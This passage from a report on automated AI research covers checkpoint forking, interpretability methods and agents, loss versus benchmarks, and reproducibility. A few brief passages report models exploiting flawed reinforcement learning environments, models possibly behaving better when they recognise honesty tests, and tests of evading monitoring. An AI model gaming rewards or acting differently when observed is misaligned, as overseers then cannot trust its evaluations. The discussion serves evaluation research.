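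Effects can also disappear at larger sizes. Meta's researchers found that annealing on the practice problems for a school mathematics test raised the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model's score by 24%, but the gain was negligible for the 405-billion-weight model. The evidence for a large decision can also be weak. In *K2-Horizon*, halving the batch in models a small fraction of the final size lowered the validation loss by 1.1% at one width and 0.4% at another, but raised it by 0.1% at a third. The team halved the batch for its largest model partly on this basis.

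All forks from one checkpoint share the seed that produced it. Running more continuations reduces the noise that arises after the fork, but to find out whether a model with a different seed would respond the same way, the researcher has to repeat the shared part of training too. With three seeds, the ten variants take as much compute as 5.7 full runs, compared with 1.9 for one seed.

Researchers can at least repeat the test from several checkpoints of the same run. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) examines when to introduce specialised data and when to lower the learning rate. The best of the shared schedules was the same whether the experiments started after 20, 30 or 40 billion tokens of training, and it did not change when Python code replaced mathematics as the specialised data.

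### Who has the checkpoints

Outside researchers can fork a run only if its developer publishes checkpoints, and open suites differ in what they provide. Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, which were trained on text in the same order, according to *LensLapse* (2026). Many of these checkpoints come from very early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), whose experiments required such early checkpoints, found that Olmo 3 has none between the start and step 1,000, and that another open model, SmolLM3, has one only every 40,000 steps. *PolyPythias* adds runs with other seeds, but only for Pythia models with up to 410 million weights. Marin's Delphi suite also includes several seeds for some of its models, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*.

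Saved weights are enough to study how a model changed during training, but an exact fork also requires the rest of the training state. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite for an experimental type of language model, provides the order of the data and 386 complete states from which anyone can resume training.

The largest and most capable models are much harder to study in this way. AI companies generally keep the intermediate checkpoints of their leading models private, so only their own staff and agents can fork those runs. *K2-Horizon* gives outsiders some access to capable models, with 380 public checkpoints across its six models. The largest model scores higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on one test of tool use. But its final weights alone take up 758 gigabytes, and few outsiders have the hardware to continue training it.

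## Measurements of model internals: what full access does and does not give

Anyone who has a model's weights can read every number the model computes while it runs. Researchers use this access in interpretability, the study of what trained models do internally. If access led quickly to understanding, machine learning research agents would have a large advantage over automated chemists, because they could find out whether a change to the training recipe helped and why.

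### Olah's comparison with neuroscience

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. In a short note from March 2021, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah, who reverse-engineers neural networks, gave six reasons why he thought these units were much easier to study than neurons in a brain.

A neuroscientist can make only noisy recordings of some of a brain's neurons, while the animal sees a limited number of stimuli. Olah could record every neuron in a network on millions of images, then return later to exactly the same neurons. Researchers can still do this, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

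Researchers also know every weight in a network, whereas even a complete map of a brain's connections would not show how strong each one is. Olah wrote that a patient researcher could read algorithms off a network's weights, and pointed to a team that had rebuilt a large part of an image model by hand and inserted it into the original. Researchers who study language models, though, rely more on experiments than on reading weights.

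Image models were also easier to study because they repeat the same neuron at every position in the picture. By Olah's count, the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 had only about 1,000 distinct neurons, while the corresponding area of the human brain has about 150 million. Language models also reuse their weights at every token, but they are now too large for anyone to study all their neurons by hand.

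Olah separated causes from coincidences by starting with random noise and adjusting the image step by step until it strongly activated a chosen neuron. The neuron was detecting heads if a whole dog's head appeared, and probably eyes if only an eye appeared. This is harder with text because nobody can change a token by a tiny amount, so studies of language models usually compare pairs of ordinary sentences.

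The ability to intervene freely is the advantage that has held up best. A researcher can switch off any neuron or set it to any value, and most current methods depend on this. Finally, many people can study exactly the same network. Olah's colleagues, for example, all knew neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 as a car detector. Language model researchers later came to share the small version of GPT-2 as a subject of study in a similar way.

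### Ablating and patching activations

A researcher can disable part of a trained model (activation ablation) or replace that part's output with its output for a different input (activation patching).

A good model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Suppose a researcher suspects that one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, helps choose the name. The researcher measures the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

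1. **Clean run.** The model processes the original sentence, and the program saves all activations. The difference is 3, in favour of "Mary".
2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes the same sentence with "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so "John" is now the right answer. The difference is −3.
3. **Patched run.** The model processes the original sentence again, but the program replaces the head's output with the one from the corrupted run. Everything after the head is computed from this new value. The difference is 1.

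The effect of the head is the patched result minus the clean one:

**effect = 1 − 3 = −2**

To ablate the head, the researcher would skip the corrupted run and set the head's output to zero, or to its average over many sentences. The difference might then fall to 0.5. Setting the output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including contributions unrelated to names, and may give later layers a value they never normally receive. Patching is more specific because it changes only what differs between the two sentences.

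Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting the clean output into the corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first direction tests whether a component is necessary and the second tests whether it is sufficient. The results can differ if another head does the same job, just as a training ablation can miss a useful part of a recipe when another part can substitute for it.

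Computer programs can repeat this for every connection in a model and keep those with the largest effects. Researchers call such a subset of components and connections a circuit. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, and measuring each one's effect exactly takes two runs per sentence, so 1,000 sentences would take about 65 million runs. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effects from gradients, which is much faster but less accurate.

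### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

The best-known reason to doubt the value of full access comes from a paper older than Olah's note, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017). Jonas and Kording took a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I, and studied it as if it were a brain. Other researchers had photographed the chip and traced its wiring, so they could simulate all 3,510 transistors while it started one of three video games.

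| Method from neuroscience | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Break one transistor at a time | 186 transistors stopped only one game, as if some existed just for Donkey Kong | They do general jobs, such as adding numbers |
| Compare activity with what is on the screen | Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples shown do not directly control brightness |
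| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types | The chip has one physical type |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | True, but it explains little about how the chip computes |

Jonas and Kording found structure in the data with every method, but no method gave them an understanding of the processor close to what an engineering student learns. More data could not have helped, because they already had all of it.

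Jonas and Kording blame the methods. They would have learned more from experiments that isolated a single computation, from a theory of which parts to look for, such as adders, and from analysis that could recover a hierarchy. Interpretability researchers can isolate a computation fairly easily because they write the model's input. They can compare two sentences that differ in one word, like the ones about Mary and John, whereas Jonas and Kording could only start up a game. A theory is harder to get. People designed the chip's adder, but nobody designed the algorithms in a language model, so researchers have no manual to consult about what to look for or whether they have found it.

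### How many explanations fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a network has only one correct explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each gave the right answer every time on their own. They also looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. The network therefore had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

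This test was lenient, since a circuit could pass even if the whole network reached the answer by another route. A stricter test required that changing neurons have the same effect as changing the matching step of a proposed algorithm. Even with only two candidate algorithms, there were 159 perfect matches. Wider networks had many more explanations, but networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer. The problem may therefore be milder in language models, which learn many tasks, but nobody can list all their circuits to check.

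Researchers can check whether repeating an analysis produces the same circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025), exact patching effects in GPT-2 small varied widely from one sentence to another, even for the same connection and task. Faster estimates of these effects added more variation, and small changes in data or settings produced very different circuits.

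Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the result depends on the analyst. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of defensible settings on GPT-2 small, for the task of choosing between two names, and obtained a circuit from 7,561 of them. Software turned each circuit into a standard statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement put the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common put it in late layers.

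The 73.2% somewhat exaggerates the conflict, because two circuits can count as disagreeing simply because one analyst chose to keep more connections. Among circuits of equal size, statements about the layers alone conflicted 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. That is still a lot of disagreement about where in the model something happens, and not much less than chance would produce.

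Makou and colleagues' result was more encouraging. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, changing only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections but did the same job. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Mahale found that the GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable in this way.

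The two studies may conflict because they varied different things. Makou and colleagues used one search method throughout, while Mahale switched between six and also changed the measure of success. An agent that sticks to one method, repeats the search and keeps the connections that recur can probably get a stable answer, although another method might give a different one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a newer way of scoring connections also makes circuits more consistent when researchers draw a new sample of sentences.

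### Features that depend on the seed

Single neurons are often a poor unit of analysis because they respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes the model's activations in terms of a long list of features. For any one token, only a few features are active. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the original activations from those few:

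**activations ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …**

Here z₁ is the strength of the first feature, d₁ is its direction in the space of activations, and b is a constant. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person would recognise, such as percentage signs or adverbs like "often".

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. Any differences between the autoencoders therefore came from the measurement method, not the model. For a Pythia model with 160 million weights, 42% of the features in one autoencoder had a close match in another. For Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, 30% did. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret, so one run misses features that another would find.

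Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that the problem is less serious than those percentages suggest. Most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The reliable ones carried most of the information GPT-2 needs to predict the next token. The unreliable ones tended to respond to details such as fragments of words, and removing large numbers of them barely changed the loss. Together, the unreliable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided it differently. Pooling several runs and keeping the features that recurred produced a more reproducible autoencoder that was about as accurate.

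A plausible explanation is weak evidence by itself. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders yielded plausible explanations even for models with random weights. This is a reason for caution about a much-discussed claim from October 2026. *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report by DeepTech深科技, says Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire found that people can explain what 90% of neurons do. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, from The Information, describes OpenAI's interest in the work. The 90% figure would mean most if the explanations also predict what happens when someone changes those neurons.

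An explanation can also be useful without being unique, if it helps someone predict or change a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in this direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it can measure progress.

### Agents as interpretability researchers

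Agents might be able to study models that are too large for people to study by hand. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested this on 84 small transformers that each implement a short program, so the correct explanations were known. For every component, an agent proposed a role and tested it by ablation or patching. The best model at identifying roles chose the correct one of five for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Another model correctly described the overall task for 83% of the circuits. The agents were usually good at forming hypotheses but failed more often at testing them, because the plan was incomplete or the code did not run.

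*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a harder search. An agent had to find the best feature for a concept, such as text in Portuguese, among 131,072 features in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights. The agent wrote its own test sentences and saw which features responded. The last part of the score used activation steering, in which the researchers added the chosen feature's direction to the model's activations as the model generated text, to see whether the text moved towards the concept.

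| Measure | Best agent | Expert's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the concept apart from other text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents were nearly as good as the expert at finding a feature that accompanies the concept, but much worse at finding one that produces it. They also often misread their own measurements. The models tested date from mid-2026, and more capable models generally scored higher, so today's best models would probably do better.

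It is less clear whether running more experiments helps. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), agents that tested competing explanations did better than a model that wrote one in a single attempt. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that more experiments made little difference when a model re-analysed six published circuits. The model came fairly close to the human experts either way.

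That agreement is hard to interpret because the model seemed to remember at least one of the published studies and could guess some other answers from superficial clues. The human answers were not always right either. One study had called a component a "previous-token" head, but in 150 ordinary texts the component attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. A network that everyone studies is convenient for people, as Olah said, but its published answers end up in the training data of the agents researchers want to test. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says the bottleneck has moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their results.

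Internal access is more immediately useful to agents when an ordinary test can show whether a change worked. In Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, agents tried to make a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear, by using activation steering to produce better training examples. In doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), an agent reads a network's internal state during training, looks for what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, the objective or the architecture. The agent's diagnosis does not have to be the only possible one, as long as the changed network learns better.

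### Where access is partial

Most of these experiments used small models with public weights. Outsiders can reach the leading companies' best models only through an interface that accepts and returns text, so only the companies can record or patch those models' activations. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has a small set of internal representations it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Outside researchers can look for something similar in open models, but they cannot repeat the measurements on Claude without Anthropic's help.

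For anyone without access to a model's weights, its written reasoning is often the best evidence of how it reached an answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

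## Tests of the metrics: validation loss against useful ability

A research agent doesn't need to know why a change helped if it has a score it can use to tell reliably which of two training recipes is better. In pretraining, the first stage, where a language model learns to predict text, that score is usually validation loss. But people want models that can write software or answer questions, so the loss is useful only to the extent that it tracks those abilities.

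### Why loss makes a good target

Loss picks up improvements that a pass-or-fail test misses. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10% to the right answer to a question and 40% to a wrong one, and a new training recipe raises the right answer's probability to 20%. The model gets the multiple-choice question wrong both times, but its loss on the right answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61 nats.

Loss is also an average over many predictions, often millions, so a few lucky guesses affect it far less than they affect the score on a small test such as AIME'24. Measuring loss takes only ordinary text, so nobody has to write questions or an answer key.

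For planning, it matters most that loss falls predictably as models grow. Researchers describe the fall with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to small training runs and extend to large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common form:

**L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ**

Here p is the number of weights, d is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Researchers estimate the other constants from the runs. If a developer splits compute between weights and tokens in the best proportion, the part of the loss above E shrinks to a fixed fraction of its previous size each time compute grows tenfold. If that fraction is 0.8, a hundred times as much compute would cut that part to 64% of its original size.

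Extrapolations can still go wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the number of weights should grow much faster than the amount of text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Because of the 2020 conclusion, several large early models were trained on too little text.

Lourie and colleagues think poor tuning is the main reason that small experiments mislead. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations they saw one, but it extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Among the smallest models, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1%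 among models with 134 million weights. Four random tries would therefore have a 28% chance of including one this good at the small size and a 73% chance at the larger size.

An agent that compares two architectures in small models with default settings may learn only which one suits the defaults. The remedy is to search carefully over the settings for each architecture, which is tedious but practical. The smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU, so 256 runs need no more compute than about a dozen of nanochat's runs that match GPT-2. Lourie and colleagues used this kind of search to study where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. They found that placing these layers before the other operations works better as models grow. The field had once taken years to settle this question.

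### Small models as a guide to training data

Comparing losses is safest when both models train on the same text. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining data and equal loss have equal abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. The result doesn't cover changes to the data, and in Marin's trial of high-quality text, a lower loss on such text went with worse test scores.

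To choose data, researchers therefore often compare the test scores of small models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this picks the right dataset. They trained 1,050 models on 25 text datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three random seeds for each combination of dataset and size. For every pair of datasets, they defined the winner as the one whose billion-weight models had the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. They checked whether the scores of smaller models gave the same winner.

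Ranking data collections by the performance of 150-million-weight models trained on them correctly predicted which of two collections would produce the better billion-weight model for about 80% of the 300 pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Training one of these small models takes roughly 2% of the compute needed for a billion-weight model. None of the eight methods tested for fitting scaling laws to several sizes made better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at one size.

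Whether 80% is good enough depends on how many decisions a developer makes. Mistakes are more likely between collections with similar scores, where a wrong choice does little harm. But if a developer made ten independent choices, each with an 80% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 11% of the time. The target models were also small. Going from 150 million to a billion weights is less than a sevenfold increase, and developers now train models hundreds of times larger than the targets.

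Some tests were much more useful for prediction than others. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave consistent rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, needed far more compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even fairly large models predicted the winner little better than chance.

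Programming tests were useless at first because the small models could solve hardly any of the problems. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that a small model gave to a correct solution, the share of right decisions rose from near chance to about 80%. The same switch helped with two mathematics tests only if the team also judged the large models by probability, instead of by whether they got the answers right. A developer who wants correct answers may not accept that change, because the small models are then no longer predicting how often the large models answer correctly.

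### Signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to tell which tests are good guides. They used two quantities:

- **Signal** is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among models trained with similar compute, divided by the average score.
- **Noise** is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by its average score.

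The signal-to-noise ratio is the first divided by the second. The table works it out for two invented tests.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest scores | 40% and 43% | 28% and 36% |
| Average score | 41.5% | 32% |
| Standard deviation over the last checkpoints | 0.2 points | 1 point |
| Signal | 0.072 | 0.25 |
| Noise | 0.0048 | 0.031 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 15 | 8 |

Test B separates the models' scores more, but Test A is probably the better guide because its scores hardly change from one checkpoint to the next. Scores on real tests also vary between checkpoints. For example, a billion-weight model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points during its last 30 checkpoints.

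Across tests, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.79 with the share of right decisions, while signal and noise each correlated weakly on their own. Noise between checkpoints closely tracked the noise from different starting weights and data orders, so researchers can estimate noise from a single run. They can reduce it by averaging several checkpoints or dropping the noisiest parts of a test. Some tests were better guides when cut to fewer than half their original questions.

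An agent could do all of this automatically. But a high ratio means only that a test is likely to rank recipes the same way for larger models, not that it measures useful ability. A test that measured only the length of a model's answers might also have a high ratio.

Predicting a score is harder than predicting which of two recipes will do better. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data on the relation between loss and test performance. They found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. The 39% may understate how often test performance is predictable, since a relation can be predictable without being linear, but a researcher would have to know its shape in advance.

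*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) contrasts the poor record of predicting downstream capabilities with the well-established scaling laws for loss. Part of the difficulty comes from how a multiple-choice test turns probabilities into scores. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but raises that of a tempting wrong answer from 15% to 35%. The loss on the right answer has improved, but the model now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a researcher would also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers.

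### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about how much loss reveals. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures for successive models and proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

**perplexity = e^(average loss per token, in nats)**

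In the earlier example, "The cat sat", the loss of 2.30 nats per token gives a perplexity of 10. This means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. With the tokenizer that split the same text into two tokens, the perplexity would be about 32.

Pachocki thinks AI's intelligence comes mostly from training a model to compress, or equivalently predict, a very large body of text, and that other methods mainly harness that intelligence. Under the proposal, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

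In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out whatever the model later gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI.

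| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score. This doesn't show that the better pretraining did any harm, because OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length and did not do this with GPT-4.5. GPT-4o, which also lacks that training, had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 and scored ten points lower, as expected. But loss did not reflect the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, or the smaller differences between Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

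*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years. An automated researcher that judged its work only by this loss would have missed nearly all of the company's progress in that time. The loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so pretraining was not exhausted.

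The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the curve's shape comes from measuring loss on a small amount of held-out text, though Mowshowitz doubts this explanation. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because each measures loss on its own text in its own units.

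Kaplan also objects that companies could evade a limit on loss. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, a company could adjust its training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

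These objections don't apply directly to a researcher who uses loss to compare two recipes and has no reason to make it look worse. Loss also has an advantage over most tests of ability, because models have not yet reached the lowest possible loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

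### When a right answer is not enough

Tests with an answer key become less useful as models improve, which limits them as an easy alternative to validation loss. When the knowledge test MMLU appeared in 2020, GPT-3 scored only 43.9%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, and companies have since stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would be a sign that the model had seen the answer key.

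SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of AI programming, had similar flaws. It gives an agent a real problem from an open-source software project and runs automatic tests on the agent's solution. OpenAI stopped relying on it in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody can tell from a score alone whether it is too high or too low.

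Even a sound automatic test can approve work that nobody would use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared automatic test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, writes that maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench submissions that automatic grading accepts. Maintainers also reject some human contributions, so the figure does not measure how much worse agents are than people.

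The gap can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent passes the tests on 60% of problems, and maintainers would accept 60% of those solutions. Another passes on 70%, and maintainers would accept half of those. The second agent scores higher on the benchmark but produces acceptable solutions to slightly fewer problems, 35% against 36%. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, tries to close this gap with FrontierCode 2.0 (October 2026), which grades code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them.

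Agents' scores are also noisier than their precision suggests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at such tasks. Single-run scores for the same model and software varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, while developers often report improvements of two or three points. In one example, a slight difference in wording led an agent to search one file instead of a whole directory, and it put its fix in the wrong place.

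The definition of success makes an even larger difference. Bjarnason and colleagues compared the share of tasks an agent solved at least once in five attempts with the share it solved every time, and found gaps of up to 24.9 percentage points. The first measure makes sense if someone can check all five attempts and keep the best, but consistency matters more to a user who gets only one attempt.

### Which research questions have crisp targets

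A target is crisp if a program can score it quickly and people would agree that a better score is a better result. The questions that AI researchers work on vary widely in this respect. From crispest to least crisp:

| Target | How a program can score it | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a kernel | Time it and compare its output with a trusted version | Performance on other chips and input sizes |
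| Pretraining loss | Measure the error on held-out text | Effects of different data, and gains from later training |
| Post-training quality | Average many tests of ability | Leaked questions, and work that has no answer key |
| Alignment properties, such as honesty | Ask questions with known answers and stage tempting situations | What the model believes, and how it behaves outside tests |

A faster kernel is useful as soon as it works, but somebody has to decide how much its output may differ from the original, because small rounding differences can make reinforcement learning collapse. Pretraining loss is nearly as clear a metric as kernel speed, as long as the data and tokenizer stay fixed. Post-training quality is harder to measure because people want many things from a finished model and disagree about how much each one matters.

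Honesty is the least clear-cut of the four. A model is dishonest if it asserts something it does not believe, but a program can usually check only whether the assertion is true. The check can therefore count an honest mistake as dishonest, or miss a true answer that the model "believed" to be false. Reading the belief from the model's activations would help, but researchers do not yet have a generally reliable way to do this. The model may also recognise the test and behave better than usual.

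Reed argues that targets of this kind will limit what automated research can achieve. If researchers in a data centre cannot observe real success, they will improve scores instead. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Reed is mainly concerned with ability outside computing, such as managing a company or negotiating, and accepts that programming is different because the text a model produces is the work itself. The same is true of much AI research.

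One reply is that researchers can break an ambiguous goal into several precise proxies, each covering part of it, as they already do. Nanochat's CORE score is one example, and FrontierCode replaces "good code" with a more specific question. Kaplan's alternative to a limit on loss would also combine several proxies: a score for ability after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

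*DataDecide* supports the reply, because the probability that small models assigned to correct programs predicted which training data would make large models better at programming. But Magnusson and colleagues could establish this only because they also trained and tested the large models. Their experiments took about 820,000 GPU-hours. A proxy needs an occasional check against the real goal, and the check may take far more compute than the proxy saves on any one decision. The check also has to be repeated at larger model sizes. In *DataDecide*, the probability measures that worked best in small models were often worse than plain accuracy in models close to the target size.

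For code, a maintainer can check this by reviewing a sample of the changes that passed, though the review is slow. If the rejected changes are badly organised, for instance, the researchers can add a test for that. An agent could repeat this many times, but its proxies would be only as good as the latest round of human reviews.

The reply is harder to defend for reinforcement learning, because training pushes a model towards whatever the proxies reward. According to 凤凰网's account of Kaplan's article, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. There is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. So training on many crisp proxies can still produce behaviour that their makers didn't want, and each flaw may be hard to find until the model has learned to exploit it.

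For honesty, researchers often lack even the expensive check. They can test whether a model admits to a mistake they planted, or whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An agent could improve both scores, but to find out whether the model had become more honest or had only learned what these tests reward, researchers would need a case where they knew independently what the model believed. They can build such cases, for example by training a small model to hide a fact they chose. They would then have to show that a method that catches this model also works on one that learned to deceive without anyone intending it.

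## Audits of published research: reproducibility failures in a fully digital field

Even with a good metric, other researchers can build on a published score only if they can get a similar one themselves. People who have tried to reproduce or replicate machine learning papers have often failed, even though an experiment should be easy to repeat when it is a program that anyone can download and run. Most of the causes of these failures have little to do with computers.

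### Early attempts

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to implement the methods of 255 papers without looking at the original code. Raff generally counted a paper as reproduced if the new program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and reproduced 162 papers (63.5%). The oldest paper dated from 1984, and a paper's age made no difference to its chances of being reproduced.

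Clear writing had the strongest link with successful reproduction. Raff succeeded with every paper that took only one reading to implement. He also succeeded more often with papers that stated their settings. Releasing code made no significant difference, but Raff did not use the released code, so this does not mean that releasing it is pointless.

Raff sent questions about 50 papers to their authors, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied but only one of the other 24. Authors who trust their results may be more likely to reply, so this difference probably overstates how much a reply helps. Still, the 50 papers seem to have been harder to reproduce than the rest, since Raff succeeded with only 46% of them, compared with 68% of the other 205. Many of the failures probably occurred because the work was poorly explained, and Raff rarely suspected that a result was false.

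The 63.5% reflects the skill and interests of one programmer, Raff, who worked on one of the papers on and off for four and a half years. Raff had access to a computing cluster but never managed to reproduce a paper that needed one.

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, tried to make its papers more reproducible in 2019. The conference asked researchers to release the code for accepted papers, required everyone who submitted a paper to fill in a checklist about their experiments, and invited volunteers to reproduce accepted papers. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% the year before to about 74%. Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, and reviewers assessed 84 of their reports.

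The effect on research quality is less clear, and Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence of one. Reviewers who knew that a paper came with code looked at the code 43% of the time. In 36% of submissions, the authors answered that error bars did not apply to their results.

Rerunning the original code also cannot show whether an idea works elsewhere. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues at Google implemented many published changes to the transformer in one codebase and compared them under the same conditions. Most did not meaningfully improve the model, and those that did were mostly small changes or ideas developed in the same codebase. The team did not tune the settings separately for every change, so some may have looked worse than they were. But the original papers had presented the changes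 as improvements to transformers in general, and an agent that took ideas from those papers would start with changes that mostly don't help in its own code.

### Leakage

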